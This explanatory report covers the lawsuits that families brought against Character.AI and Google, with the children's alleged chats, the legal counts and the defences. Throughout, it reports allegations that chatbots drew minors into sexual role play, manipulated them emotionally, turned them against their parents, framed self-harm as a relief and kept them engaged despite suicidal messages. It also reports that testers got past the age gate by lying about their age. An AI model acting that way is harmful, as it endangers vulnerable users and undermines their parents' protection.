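# The Texas, Colorado and New York families' lawsuits against Character.AI

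## Character.AI, the Garcia case and the four suits that followed

Between December 2024 and September 2025, five families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought four federal lawsuits over Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots that play characters. The parents alleged that the chatbots had drawn their children into sexual conversations and manipulated them emotionally. Three of the four suits also involved self-harm, a suicide attempt or a suicide. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had filed the first suit of this kind in October 2024, after her son died. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with these families (Fortune, 2026), and no court decided whether the families' accounts were true.

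An American civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) sets out what happened, names the laws the defendant allegedly broke and asks the court for money or an order. The plaintiff's lawyers usually write it before the defendant has answered and before either side can demand the other's documents, so its claims are untested when it becomes public. The Texas families' *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), by Matthew Bergman, Meetali Jain and colleagues, is 126 pages long. The defendants could use their own records to confirm or refute some of its contents, such as the screenshots of chats that one boy's parents took from his phone. In passages about what the companies knew or intended, the lawyers often write "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs think a claim is true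 but cannot yet show it from their own knowledge.

### How the app works

Character.AI runs in a web browser and as a phone app. Users pick a character and exchange typed messages with it, with no fixed script or set end. Some characters imitate celebrities or figures from films, games and anime, while others pose as tutors or psychologists. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, generates each reply by predicting a plausible continuation of the conversation.

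*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that users made most of the characters. The Texas complaint, drawing partly on the company's own instructions, describes how they did it. The creator enters a name, a picture, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a greeting that opens the chat. An optional "definition" can hold any text, though creators mostly use it for sample dialogue. The creator also picks a voice and decides whether the character will be public, open only to people with a link, or private. Anyone who chats can add a "persona", a description of themselves that presumably affects the replies. The creator writes only the character's greeting, the model generates the rest of its speech, and the creator cannot read what the character tells other users.

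This arrangement affects whom a family can hold liable, because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act largely protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. The Texas families' lawyers therefore argued that the words came from Character Technologies, Inc., the company behind the app. They said that a character's creator only adds context, while the company trains the model and controls its output, and that a character may act sexually even when its creator has told it not to. The last point is an allegation about how well the controls worked. The claim that no third party writes the replies is harder to dispute, although the creator's text and the user's messages both influence them.

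In November 2023, Character.AI introduced characters that speak aloud for paying subscribers. It extended the feature to everyone around March 2024 and added two-way voice calls that June. According to the Texas complaint, users had downloaded the app more than 10 million times. Until July 2024, Apple's store listed it as suitable for ages 12 and up, so parental controls set at that age allowed it. CBS News reported that by the time of the Colorado suits, the app was rated "Teen" in Google's store and "17+" in Apple's. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026), an article on a consumer site that follows class actions, reports that in late October 2025, after the last of the four suits, the company announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November.

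### The founders and the Google deal

At Google, Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot called Meena with help from Noam Shazeer. Google declined to release it. According to the Texas complaint, the company considered Meena too dangerous and found that it fell short of its safety standards. The two men left Google and founded Character Technologies in November 2021. Their product, Character.AI, went online in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. By March 2023 the company was backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and valued at more than a billion dollars, although Dupré notes that it had no revenue.

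Google remained involved, and in May 2023 it announced a partnership to supply the computing infrastructure Character.AI used to train and run its models. One of the startup's founding engineers said in a video for Google Cloud that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips.

On 2 August 2024 the founders told their staff about a much larger deal. Google paid about $2.7 billion to rehire both men, hire several key employees and license Character.AI's language models. The Texas complaint, citing a quarterly securities filing by Google's parent company, Alphabet, puts the payment at $2.7 billion in cash plus $410 million for "intangible assets". It estimates that Shazeer personally gained between $750 million and $1 billion. Google did not buy the company, and the defendants described the licence as non-exclusive. Character.AI kept the app running but stopped building its own models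 and began adapting openly available ones, such as Meta's Llama.

The deal is a large part of why the families sued Google as well as the startup. The Texas complaint alleges, on information and belief, that Google and the founders agreed that the two men would leave temporarily, develop the technology beyond the reach of Google's safety rules and then bring it back. Their return for $2.7 billion is consistent with that account, but also with a simpler one in which Google let two engineers go and later paid heavily to get them back. The cloud partnership is better established, because Google announced it publicly. But supplying computing power to a company is very different from designing its product, and the complaint relies on further allegations, again largely on information and belief, to call Google "effectively a co-creator" of the app.

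Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI, and Character Technologies entered bankruptcy in October 2026, Dupré reports.

### Megan Garcia's suit

Sewell Setzer III, the eldest of lawyer Megan Garcia's three sons, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. On 22 October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Alphabet in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 6:24-cv-01903), alleging that they had knowingly marketed a dangerous product to children and caused her son's death. Tech Justice Law Project's press release on the filing, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, lists chats in which a bot posed as a licensed therapist, encouraged suicidal thoughts and talked with the boy in highly sexual terms. In her statement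 to a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia described herself as the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide. A federal judge let most of the claims go forward in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

### The plaintiffs' lawyers

The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021, represented Garcia and the families in all four later suits. The firm had set out to hold social media companies liable under product liability law, which covers products such as faulty cars and unsafe toys, and it likewise treated the chatbot app as a defective product.

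The Social Media Victims Law Center worked on the Garcia and Texas cases with the Tech Justice Law Project, which is directed by Meetali Jain. The project sues technology companies and supports other litigants' arguments in existing cases. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns to change the technology industry's incentives, gave expert advice in Garcia's suit. For the September 2025 suits, the Social Media Victims Law Center worked with the law firm McKool Smith. Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC* also lists McKool Smith among the firms in the Texas case, but does not show which side each firm is on.

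### The four later suits

All four suits name the same five defendants as Garcia's: Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Alphabet.

| Suit | Court and number | Filed | Plaintiffs | Child, age and state | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Texas case | Eastern District of Texas, 2:24-cv-01014 | 9 December 2024 | A.F. for J.F.; A.R. for B.R. | J.F., 17, and B.R., 11, Texas | J.F.: self-harm, violence towards his parents, sexual content. B.R.: sexual content |
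| The Peralta case | District of Colorado, 1:25-cv-02907 | 15 September 2025 | Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta | Juliana Peralta, 13, Colorado | Sexual and manipulative chats; death by suicide |
| The second Colorado case | District of Colorado, 1:25-cv-02906 | 15 September 2025 | E.S. and K.S. for T.S. | T.S., 13, Colorado | Obscene chats; isolation and confusion |
| The New York case | Northern District of New York, Albany Division | 16 September 2025 | P.J. for "Nina" | "Nina", 15, New York | Sexual role play, manipulation; suicide attempt |

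The initials and the name "Nina" protect the children's privacy. In each of these cases a parent sues on the child's behalf. Juliana Peralta's parents sue for themselves and as her "successors-in-interest", which means they take over the legal claims she would have had if she had lived.

The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) swaps the parents' surnames in its announcement of the three September suits, calling them Cynthia Peralta and William Montoya. NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* (2025) names them as Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, which matches the docket title in Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025). CBS News, which visited the family's home, also names the mother as Cynthia Montoya.

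Sources differ by a day on the filing dates. On Tuesday 16 September, the law firm announced all three suits as filed "today", but MLex's *Character Technologies, Google face claims over child safety in Colorado* (2025) had reported both Colorado suits on Monday evening. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports that the three complaints were filed on Monday and Tuesday, and Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025) dates the New York case to Tuesday. The Business Wire version of the firm's release gives case numbers for the Colorado suits but not for the New York one.

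The title page of the Texas complaint shows the wrong case number, 6:24-cv-01903, which belongs to Garcia's Florida case and was apparently left over from her papers. The court's stamp shows the correct number, 2:24-cv-01014. Two families filed the complaint together, one from Upshur County and the other from neighbouring Gregg County. They could sue in federal court because they and the defendants came from different states and more than $75,000 was at stake.

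Juliana Peralta died on 8 November 2023, about three months before Sewell Setzer, but her parents sued almost eleven months after Garcia did. T.S.'s parents discovered their daughter's use of the app in August 2025 and sued within weeks.

### How many families sued

Counts of the lawsuits differ slightly. *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots' Harm To Minors* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, reported on 25 September 2025 that the three new cases brought the number of known suits over harm to minors to six. Garcia's suit and the four in the table make five, and Mealey's does not name a sixth. It may have counted the two Texas families separately, since the Social Media Victims Law Center lists six families in five suits. It could equally have included another case that drew little notice.

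It is also unclear whether more families sued later. Levine wrote in June 2026 that families represented by the Social Media Victims Law Center and other firms had continued to file, but the article's examples, the Peralta case and the suits for surviving children in Colorado and New York, all date from September 2025. The article gives no name, court or number for any newer case, so its statement is weak evidence that one exists.

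The later suits that sources identify came from states. Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, becoming the first state to bring a case over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Its attorney general accused the company of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Levine reports that Pennsylvania sued in May 2026, alleging that the app's characters had practised medicine without a licence, including one that posed as a psychiatrist and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number.

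## What the families say happened to their children

Four of the five children used Character.AI without their parents' knowledge. The mother of the fifth, the New York girl called "Nina", knew about the app but thought it helped with creative writing. The evidence behind the families' complaints varies widely. Reporters have read about 300 pages of Juliana Peralta's chats, while the Texas complaint quotes none of B.R.'s chats in its account of her.

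### J.F. (Texas)

J.F. is an autistic boy from Upshur County in East Texas. According to the Texas complaint, he began struggling at school shortly before the Covid pandemic, when the school was not following his special education plan. His parents tried homeschooling, and he thrived until around the summer of 2023. They allowed no social media, limited his free screen time to two hours a day and set Apple's parental controls to block any app with an age rating above 12. Character.AI was rated 12+, so J.F. could download it without asking them, and he did in about April 2023, when he was 15.

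His family noticed a change soon afterwards. He almost stopped talking, hid in his room and lost 20 pounds in a few months. He had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. That autumn he asked to go back to public school, but his parents thought he had become too aggressive to be safe around other pupils. If they cut his screen time, he screamed that they were destroying his life and threatened to report them for child abuse. He tried to run away a few times. A psychologist and other therapists could not explain what was wrong. His mother, who was sometimes afraid to be alone with him, began researching inpatient facilities.

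She took his phone three times. The first time, in September 2023, he pushed her, and she found nothing in his texts, emails or notes. The second time, in late October, he punched, kicked and bit her. About a week later she took it while he was asleep and found a message urging a younger sibling to download Character.AI, with a screenshot of a chat that was negative about her and her husband. She then opened the app for the first time.

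The complaint reproduces screenshots of the chats she found. In one, a character named Shonie told J.F. that it had hurt itself when it was sad and that "it felt good for a moment". The lawyers say J.F. had not asked about self-harm. techyes' *Character ai lawsuit teen harmful messages mental health* (2024), an online article that draws on the screenshots, gives the rest of the sentence, "but I'm glad I stopped", which the lawyers' summary leaves out. Those words make the message less encouraging of self-harm, although it still presented self-harm to a teenager as a relief.

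J.F. later began to injure himself and told his mother the app had taught him how. The passages the lawyers quote contain no instructions, so that claim depends on what he told her. The evidence that characters turned him against seeking help is more direct. When he wrote that he planned to show his injuries to his parents so they could help him, a character replied that they did not "sound like the type of people to care". J.F. answered, "You're right." Another character blamed his parents for his self-harm.

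Some characters discouraged J.F. from harming himself. One asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and advised him to "call a hotline or something" first. Another, Bully Xiao, criticised him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention. The lawyers acknowledge both exchanges but call them exceptions. They argue that the app should have directed any user who mentioned self-harm to help, whichever character they were talking to.

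Many of the other chats were about his parents' rules. J.F. wrote that his parents could be "overprotective to a degree", and a character answered that they were "way too protective". When his mother forgot to buy something he needed for drawing, another character suggested that his parents wanted to take the joy out of his life. A character that posed as a psychologist wrote that his parents had almost stolen his childhood. Others told him they adored him. J.F. stopped going to church and said he no longer believed in God. His mother found chats that used Bible passages to argue that Christians were sexist and hypocritical. The complaint describes at least one sexual chat with an incest theme, which the bot continued after J.F. objected.

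Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, an NPR report on the case, quotes the best-known message, which the bot sent after J.F. complained about limits on his screen time. The bot wrote that it was sometimes "not surprised" to see news such as "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse". It added, "I just have no hope for your parents," with a frowning face.

The complaint's introduction says the app told J.F. that murdering his parents "was a reasonable response" to the limits. That overstates the message, which expressed sympathy for children who kill abusive parents and implied that J.F.'s situation was comparable. It did not tell him to hurt anyone or explain how. In a separate chat, a character modelled on the singer Billie Eilish called him a "spoiled kid" and urged him to "just do something" about his parents. The lawyers present both chats as encouragement to murder,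 but the second did not specify what he should do or mention killing.

By the time the family sued in December 2024, J.F. had a phone that could only call and text. The following September, his mother told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he had needed psychiatric hospitalisations and was living in a residential treatment centre, where he required constant monitoring "to keep him alive" (*Testimony of A.F.*, 2025). She also described him injuring himself in front of her and his siblings, and said that her other children were traumatised. Her statement is the fullest public account of his later health, but it is a parent's account and includes no doctor's opinion of why he was still so ill almost two years after his parents found the chats.

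She had stayed anonymous until that hearing. By November 2025 she was speaking to ABC News under her own name, as Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025) shows.

### B.R. (Texas)

B.R. was 11 when her mother sued. Her mother, who works with middle school pupils, often took her to the after-school youth groups she organised. At one of them, when B.R. was nine and in third grade, a sixth grader showed her Character.AI. B.R. then downloaded it on her own device, "presumably registering as a user older than she was", according to the Texas complaint. The lawyers believe she used it for almost two years. Her mother found out in October 2024.

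The family alleges that the app repeatedly exposed B.R. to sexualised conversations unsuitable for her age, and that she developed sexualised behaviour early as a result. The family also says she became dependent on the app and kept looking for ways to use it after her mother restricted her devices. Her suit does not allege self-harm or violence.

The complaint covers B.R. in eight paragraphs. It does not name the characters she talked to or explain how her mother discovered the app. Readers therefore cannot judge what the bots wrote to her, though they can to some extent for J.F. The lawyers say both children told the bots they were minors, which would matter if B.R. had registered with a false age.

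### Juliana Peralta (Colorado)

Juliana was 13 and lived in Thornton, a suburb of Denver. She was an honour roll student who loved art, music and anime. Her parents told CBS's *60 Minutes* that she had mild anxiety but was doing well. They kept the family's devices in the hallway overnight, and her mother, Cynthia Montoya, occasionally checked the apps on Juliana's phone. Juliana began using Character.AI in August 2023 without her parents' knowledge.

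Juliana talked most with Hero, a bot modelled on a character in the video game *Omori*. A Washington Post reporter read 300 pages of her conversations for *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). The article describes how Juliana felt left out by her friends and Hero promised never to leave her out. Hero also suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt. But the lawsuit alleges that it kept encouraging her to return to the app, and that the bots' messages were meant to convince her they were better than human friends.

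The conversations became darker. According to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), which accompanied the *60 Minutes* report, Juliana told Hero 55 times that she was feeling suicidal. She used the app for less than three months, so she told Hero this more than once every two days on average. In October 2023 she wrote that she was going to write a suicide letter. Hero asked her to stop and replied, "We have to work through this together, you and I." The Washington Post found that Hero's tone stayed optimistic even then.

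Juliana's parents say that the company never alerted them, reported her plans to the authorities, directed her to help or ended the chats. A spokesperson confirmed to The Washington Post that Character.AI first added a pop-up pointing users to a suicide prevention line around October 2024, almost a year after Juliana died. The Hero bot did tell Juliana to go to a therapist appointment that Montoya, her mother, had made for her. Juliana died by suicide on 8 November 2023, about a week before the appointment.

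Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the newspaper that a chatbot should steer a suicidal user towards crisis lines, professionals or trusted adults. Hero did suggest that Juliana turn to other people, but it also presented itself as her partner in solving her problems, and it had no way to alert anyone.

In CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*, Montoya said that Hero answered her daughter Juliana's suicidal messages with "a pep talk", and that Juliana might as well have been telling a wall. Montoya had noticed that Juliana was quieter, moodier and on her phone more than usual, but thought she was just growing up and texting friends. She said she would like to think that, without the app, Juliana would have kept coming to her for help.

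The lawsuit also alleges that Juliana's schoolwork suffered and that she lost sleep. According to IBTimes UK's *'You're Mine to Do Whatever I Want'*, the lawsuit alleges that bots messaged her when she stopped replying. Her parents also allege that characters drew her into sexually explicit conversations. Montoya told *60 Minutes* that 10 to 20 bots had such conversations with her daughter and that Juliana never started one.

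The family did not learn about any of this for more than a year. Six months after the death, they received the police report, which noted that Character.AI was open on Juliana's phone. Montoya did not know the app and associated it with her daughter's interest in Disney and anime. In 2025 she found social media posts in which Juliana had written about her mental health, and she contacted the Social Media Victims Law Center. A technical consultant then recovered the chats from the phone.

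One of those posts appeared to refer to suicide, which casts doubt on the Social Media Victims Law Center's statement that Juliana expressed suicidal thoughts "only to the chatbots", although she plainly did so most often in the chats.

Juliana's lawyers also point out that she wrote "I will shift" in her notebooks, a phrase Sewell Setzer had written repeatedly in his own journal. "Shifting" is the idea, found on online forums, that a person can move their consciousness into another reality. Juliana had discussed it with Hero. But the complaint, as quoted in Futurism's *Reality Check*, concedes that she may have learned the term elsewhere and that her parents do not know whether she did. The notebooks therefore show that the two teenagers shared a belief, and the suit makes the narrower claim that Hero reinforced it.

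### T.S. (Colorado)

T.S., a 13-year-old girl from Larimer County, needed a smartphone to run life-saving apps for a medical condition. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, her parents used Google Family Link, a parental control service, to block internet and app access, and they vetted every app she asked for. The firm says she still reached Character.AI through "device and app backdoors" but does not explain how. Her parents found out in August 2025.

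They allege that chatbots held obscene conversations with her that left her isolated and confused. Class Law Group's *Character.AI Child Safety Risks & Injuries*, a page by lawyers seeking similar clients, quotes the complaint as calling the content "deeply disturbing, graphic, and obscene" and says that a bot would not take no for an answer. The Washington Post reports that, according to her family, she became addicted to the app. None of these accounts mentions self-harm.

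By August 2025, Character.AI had introduced protections for teenagers. If she was using the app in 2025, those protections either failed or did not apply to her, perhaps because she had given a false age. It is unclear which, because the published accounts do not include the date she joined or the age she entered.

### "Nina" (New York)

Nina, from Saratoga County, was 14 at the time of the main events and 15 when her mother sued. She loved storytelling. Her mother believed the characters on the app helped children write and were safe for children 12 and older.

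*More families sue Character.AI developer*, a CNN report by Gold, covers the complaint from Nina's family. The complaint describes characters from children's books, including the Harry Potter series, that moved into sexual role play and spoke to Nina as if they owned her. Another character told her that her mother was mistreating her and was "not a good mother". Once, when parental time limits were about to lock the app, Nina wrote that she wanted to die. The family says the bot carried on the conversation.

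In December 2024 Nina's mother, already worried about how much her daughter wanted to use Character.AI, read about Sewell Setzer's death and permanently blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide and spent five days in intensive care, according to The Washington Post. In a letter written beforehand, she said the bots had made her feel loved and given her an escape. The Social Media Victims Law Center reports that she has recovered, has stopped using the app and is "back to her old self".

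The time limits and final block that Nina's mother set both worked as intended. The family alleges that by then the app had made Nina so attached to it that losing access became dangerous. Gold reports that two of the three September 2025 suits also allege that Family Link failed to protect the children and led parents to think the app was safe. T.S.'s suit is evidently one of the two, but Gold does not identify the other.

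### Character.AI's response

Character.AI did not publicly respond to each of the chats the families described. After the Texas suit, a spokesperson told NPR that the company did not comment on pending litigation, but said it had a separate model for teenagers that reduced "the likelihood of encountering sensitive or suggestive content".

In September 2025 the company said its "hearts go out to the families" and offered condolences to Juliana's family. It said it invested "tremendous resources" in safety, and pointed to its self-harm resources, a separate version of the app for under-18s and a feature called Parental Insights. It also worked with outside groups such as ConnectSafely, which reviewed new features before release. J.F. and Juliana had both stopped using the app by November 2023, before the company introduced most of these measures.

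When the company barred minors from open-ended chat that autumn, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, called the decision a "bold step forward". *60 Minutes* tested the new rules in late 2025, and its staff easily got past them by lying about their age. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting.

### Shared patterns and missing records

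All five families describe sexual conversations, and most say their child withdrew from other people. In their accounts, characters directly attacked J.F.'s and Nina's parents, but Hero urged Juliana to confide in people she knew. The parents' precautions failed in different ways. Apple's controls let J.F. download the app, which met the age limit his parents had set, and T.S. somehow got around a general block.

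Outside testing makes the sexual allegations more plausible. In 2025 researchers from two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, posed as children on Character.AI for 50 hours. Class Law Group reports that they logged 669 harmful interactions and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. The results show that accounts registered to children could receive such content, but not how often an ordinary child would, because the testers were adults looking for problems.

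It is harder to establish what the bots wrote to these particular children. The lawyers say in the Texas complaint that its screenshots are "just a fraction" of what J.F.'s parents found and captured, and that only the defendants held the rest of the data. They add that users have difficulty downloading their chat histories and that some histories are lost when the app is upgraded, but they believe the company kept everything to train its models.

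Character.AI also lets users rewrite a bot's replies, which could make a screenshot misleading. The app labels such replies "edited", and the families' lawyers told NPR that none of the chats they cited had been changed. It is less clear how J.F.'s own messages shaped the replies, since a few screenshots cannot show what came before them or how typical they were.

The complete logs could have resolved that question, and might also have shown how often characters advised J.F. to get help. Some of the evidence may also be on his iPad, which his parents locked in a safe. He had changed the passcode, refused to unlock it and said he would destroy it if they gave it back.

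## The shared legal claims and the companies' defences

The Texas families' lawyers made ten claims, known as counts. The companies had already argued their main defences to similar claims, apart from arbitration, in Garcia. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on those arguments in her *Order* (2025) and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was deciding motions to dismiss, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true and considered only whether they would amount to valid claims. Her ruling did not bind the judges in Texas, Colorado or New York, who would have applied their own states' law to most of the counts.

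### The ten counts in Texas

| Count | Claim | What the families must prove | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Strict liability, design defect | An unreasonably dangerous design caused the harm, and a safer one was available | Character Technologies, Google |
| II | Strict liability, failure to warn | The defendants gave no adequate warning of a danger they knew or should have known about, and this caused the harm | All |
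| III | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | The company collected data from a child under 13 without proper notice and parental consent | Character Technologies |
| IV | Aiding and abetting | Google knew of the others' wrongdoing and gave substantial help | Google |
| V | Negligence per se | The company broke a law that protects children from sexual abuse, and this caused the harm | Character Technologies |
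| VI | Negligence, design defect | Careless design caused the harm | All |
| VII | Negligence, failure to warn | A careless failure to warn caused the harm | All |
| VIII | Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct, intentional or reckless, caused severe distress | All |
| IX | Unjust enrichment | The defendants gained a benefit from the children that it would be unfair to keep without paying | All |
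| X | Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | A false, misleading or deceptive practice caused a loss | All |

Strict liability depends on the product's condition, while negligence depends on its maker's conduct. Pleading both meant that the negligence counts might survive if a court decided that an app is not a product. Both negligence counts name every defendant, but the paragraphs under them in the Texas complaint describe only Character.AI's conduct. Google and the founders had objected to a similar grouping of defendants in Garcia, where Conway found the complaint "not a model of clarity" but clear enough to answer.

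The failure-to-warn claims are unusually concrete in J.F.'s case because a 17+ rating would have triggered his parents' controls and stopped him from downloading Character.AI without permission. His lawyers write that his mother relied on the rating "in allowing" the download, but elsewhere they say she knew nothing about the download. Both can be true only if she relied on the rating through the controls. The Garcia defendants argued that a parent must describe a habit of monitoring her child's technology or reading warnings, but Conway knew of no authority for that requirement.

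Negligence also requires a duty of care. In Garcia the companies said they had no special relationship with Sewell Setzer that obliged them to prevent his suicide. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for such a relationship, but she held that the complaint alleged enough to establish a duty under Florida law, which imposes one on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it. The Texas families' lawyers argued that a special relationship existed because the company targeted minors, and that by charging for access it took on the duty a business owes to visitors on its premises.

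The families' negligence per se count refers to laws against soliciting minors but names no statute. The complaint's opening summary lists Google as a defendant to this claim and bases it partly on laws about unlicensed therapy and incitement, but the count itself includes neither Google nor those laws. Garcia's lawyers had named a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. The companies answered that the chats did not do this, and Conway let the claim proceed after noting that both sides had offered only conclusory statements on the point.

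The COPPA count could help only B.R., who was nine when she first used the app, because J.F. was already 15. More fundamentally, COPPA leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general and has no provision for suits by individuals. The lawyers cite the commission's privacy rule and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but the commission enforces that ban too. The COPPA count was probably the weakest of the ten, although parents can sometimes bring privacy claims over the same facts under state law.

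Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, and that the conduct was directed at Sewell while his mother was not present. The second objection would carry less weight in Texas, where the parents sued on behalf of living children. But Texas courts reserve this claim for cases in which the law offers no other remedy. The parents' lawyers assert that none exists, which is hard to reconcile with their nine other counts.

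The lawyers' unjust enrichment claim is that the company benefited from the children's data by using it to train its models. Character Technologies argued in Garcia that Sewell had received the app's premium features in return, and Google argued that it had received nothing from him directly. Conway held that Google's access to models trained on user data would be too indirect a benefit, but that access to Sewell's own data might be enough. She was not ready to decide whether use of the app was adequate compensation for his data.

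The Texas deceptive practices count concerns characters that insist they are real people, characters labelled as psychologists or therapists, and realistic voice calls. The families ask for triple damages, citing the cost of therapy and disrupted schooling. Conway allowed a similar claim under Florida law because Garcia alleged that Sewell had believed the characters were real, but noted that Garcia had not alleged he believed the therapist characters were licensed. A defendant in Texas would also ask whether either child had bought anything, since the state's act defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services by purchase or lease.

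### Safer designs and the demand for a shutdown

To support the design claims, the Texas lawyers listed changes that they said Character.AI could have made:

- limit the app to adults, or at least limit explicit material to them, and charge every user a subscription fee as an age barrier;
- add parental controls, protective default settings and an easy way to report harm;
- warn users clearly and make the disclaimers more prominent;
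- stop characters from saying "I", using fillers such as "um", expressing emotions or opinions, or telling stories about their lives;
- drop lifelike voices, and make the chat window look less like a messaging app, without the dots that suggest a person typing.

The first three groups would leave the characters largely unchanged. The last two would remove much of what people came for, since it is hard to portray a fictional character that cannot say "I". The company could therefore argue that the last two were not reasonable alternatives.

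The lawyers also point out that Character.AI introduced new safeguards on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued. Federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove an earlier defect, but let them use it to prove that the measure was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

Besides compensation and punitive damages, the families asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants could show that they had fixed its defects. The order would cover adults too unless the company could reliably tell who was a minor. For the data claim, the lawyers listed remedies from mildest to most severe. The first would require the company to disclose how it had collected and used minors' data. Others would make it label such data in future, limit the data's use in training and add filters for self-harm content. The last was algorithmic disgorgement, which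 means deleting models developed with improperly obtained data. The families also wanted to stop the distribution of technology derived from users' data, which could affect Google as the licensee of the company's models.

In two of the counts, the Texas families ask for "wrongful death damages", although both children were alive. The phrase was probably left over from Garcia's court filings, like the case number on the title page.

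### The September 2025 suits

The three later suits kept the central claim that Character.AI was a defective product. The Peralta complaint, as quoted by NTD, calls Google "effectively a co-creator" of the app, in a sentence identical to one in the Texas complaint. Juliana Peralta's parents likewise asked a court to order the app removed until the company had fixed its defects.

They added a claim for wrongful death, which the Texas families had not made. It lets relatives seek compensation for a death that someone else wrongfully caused. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* (2025), which announced the three suits, highlights another new claim, brought by Nina and her mother against Google. They alleged that the app's Google Play rating was fraudulent because it presented the app as safe for children as young as 13.

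The rating claim concerns a statement in Google's own store, so it does not depend on whether Google helped build Character.AI. But Google could answer that its store's ratings come from the International Age Rating Coalition, which rates apps using questionnaires that developers fill in. The family would then have to show that Google knew the rating was false and that Nina's mother relied on it.

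It is less clear which of the ten Texas counts the later suits dropped. The Texas deceptive practices act would not normally cover families in Colorado and New York, though both states have their own consumer laws. Fortune lists deceptive trade practices among the claims in the cases that settled in 2026 but does not identify which families made that claim. COPPA would have been of little use to Juliana or Nina because both were at least 13 when they used the app.

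### Whether an app is a product

Product liability law developed around physical objects such as cars and water heaters. In Garcia, the companies argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. Courts had also generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. In one case that Conway discussed, a mother could not bring a product liability claim over a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son.

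The Texas lawyers answered that the app has a definite appearance, operates through swipes and gestures, and reaches every user as an identical copy. The last point is true of the downloaded software, but the replies that allegedly hurt J.F. came from his own conversations.

Courts had split over whether social media platforms were products. A California state court had said Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state had allowed product claims over particular features of several platforms. Conway also relied on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned its design and not any idea it conveyed.

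The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida made the same distinction. It treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Conway's examples of design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content.

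Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as a sign that courts are extending this focus on design from social media to AI. Goldman is more sceptical, writing in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would encourage more suits but that such early wins might give plaintiffs "false hope".

### Free speech and Section 230

In their broadest defence, the companies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because chatbot output is speech that users have a right to receive. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Character.AI compared the case to a 1980s suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, in which parents blamed one of his songs for their son's suicide. A California court rejected that suit.

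Conway first held that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. Garcia's demands helped the company make this argument because she sought to restrict the app's distribution. An order taking Character.AI offline for adults, as the Texas families wanted, would have strengthened the argument further.

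But Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The companies had compared chatbots to video game characters and social media without explaining which similarities mattered. She drew on a 2024 Supreme Court concurrence in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether people make an expressive choice when they leave decisions about content to an AI system. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked closer to that situation than to a person's own message. She did not hold that the output was unprotected, and the companies could have raised the point again later.

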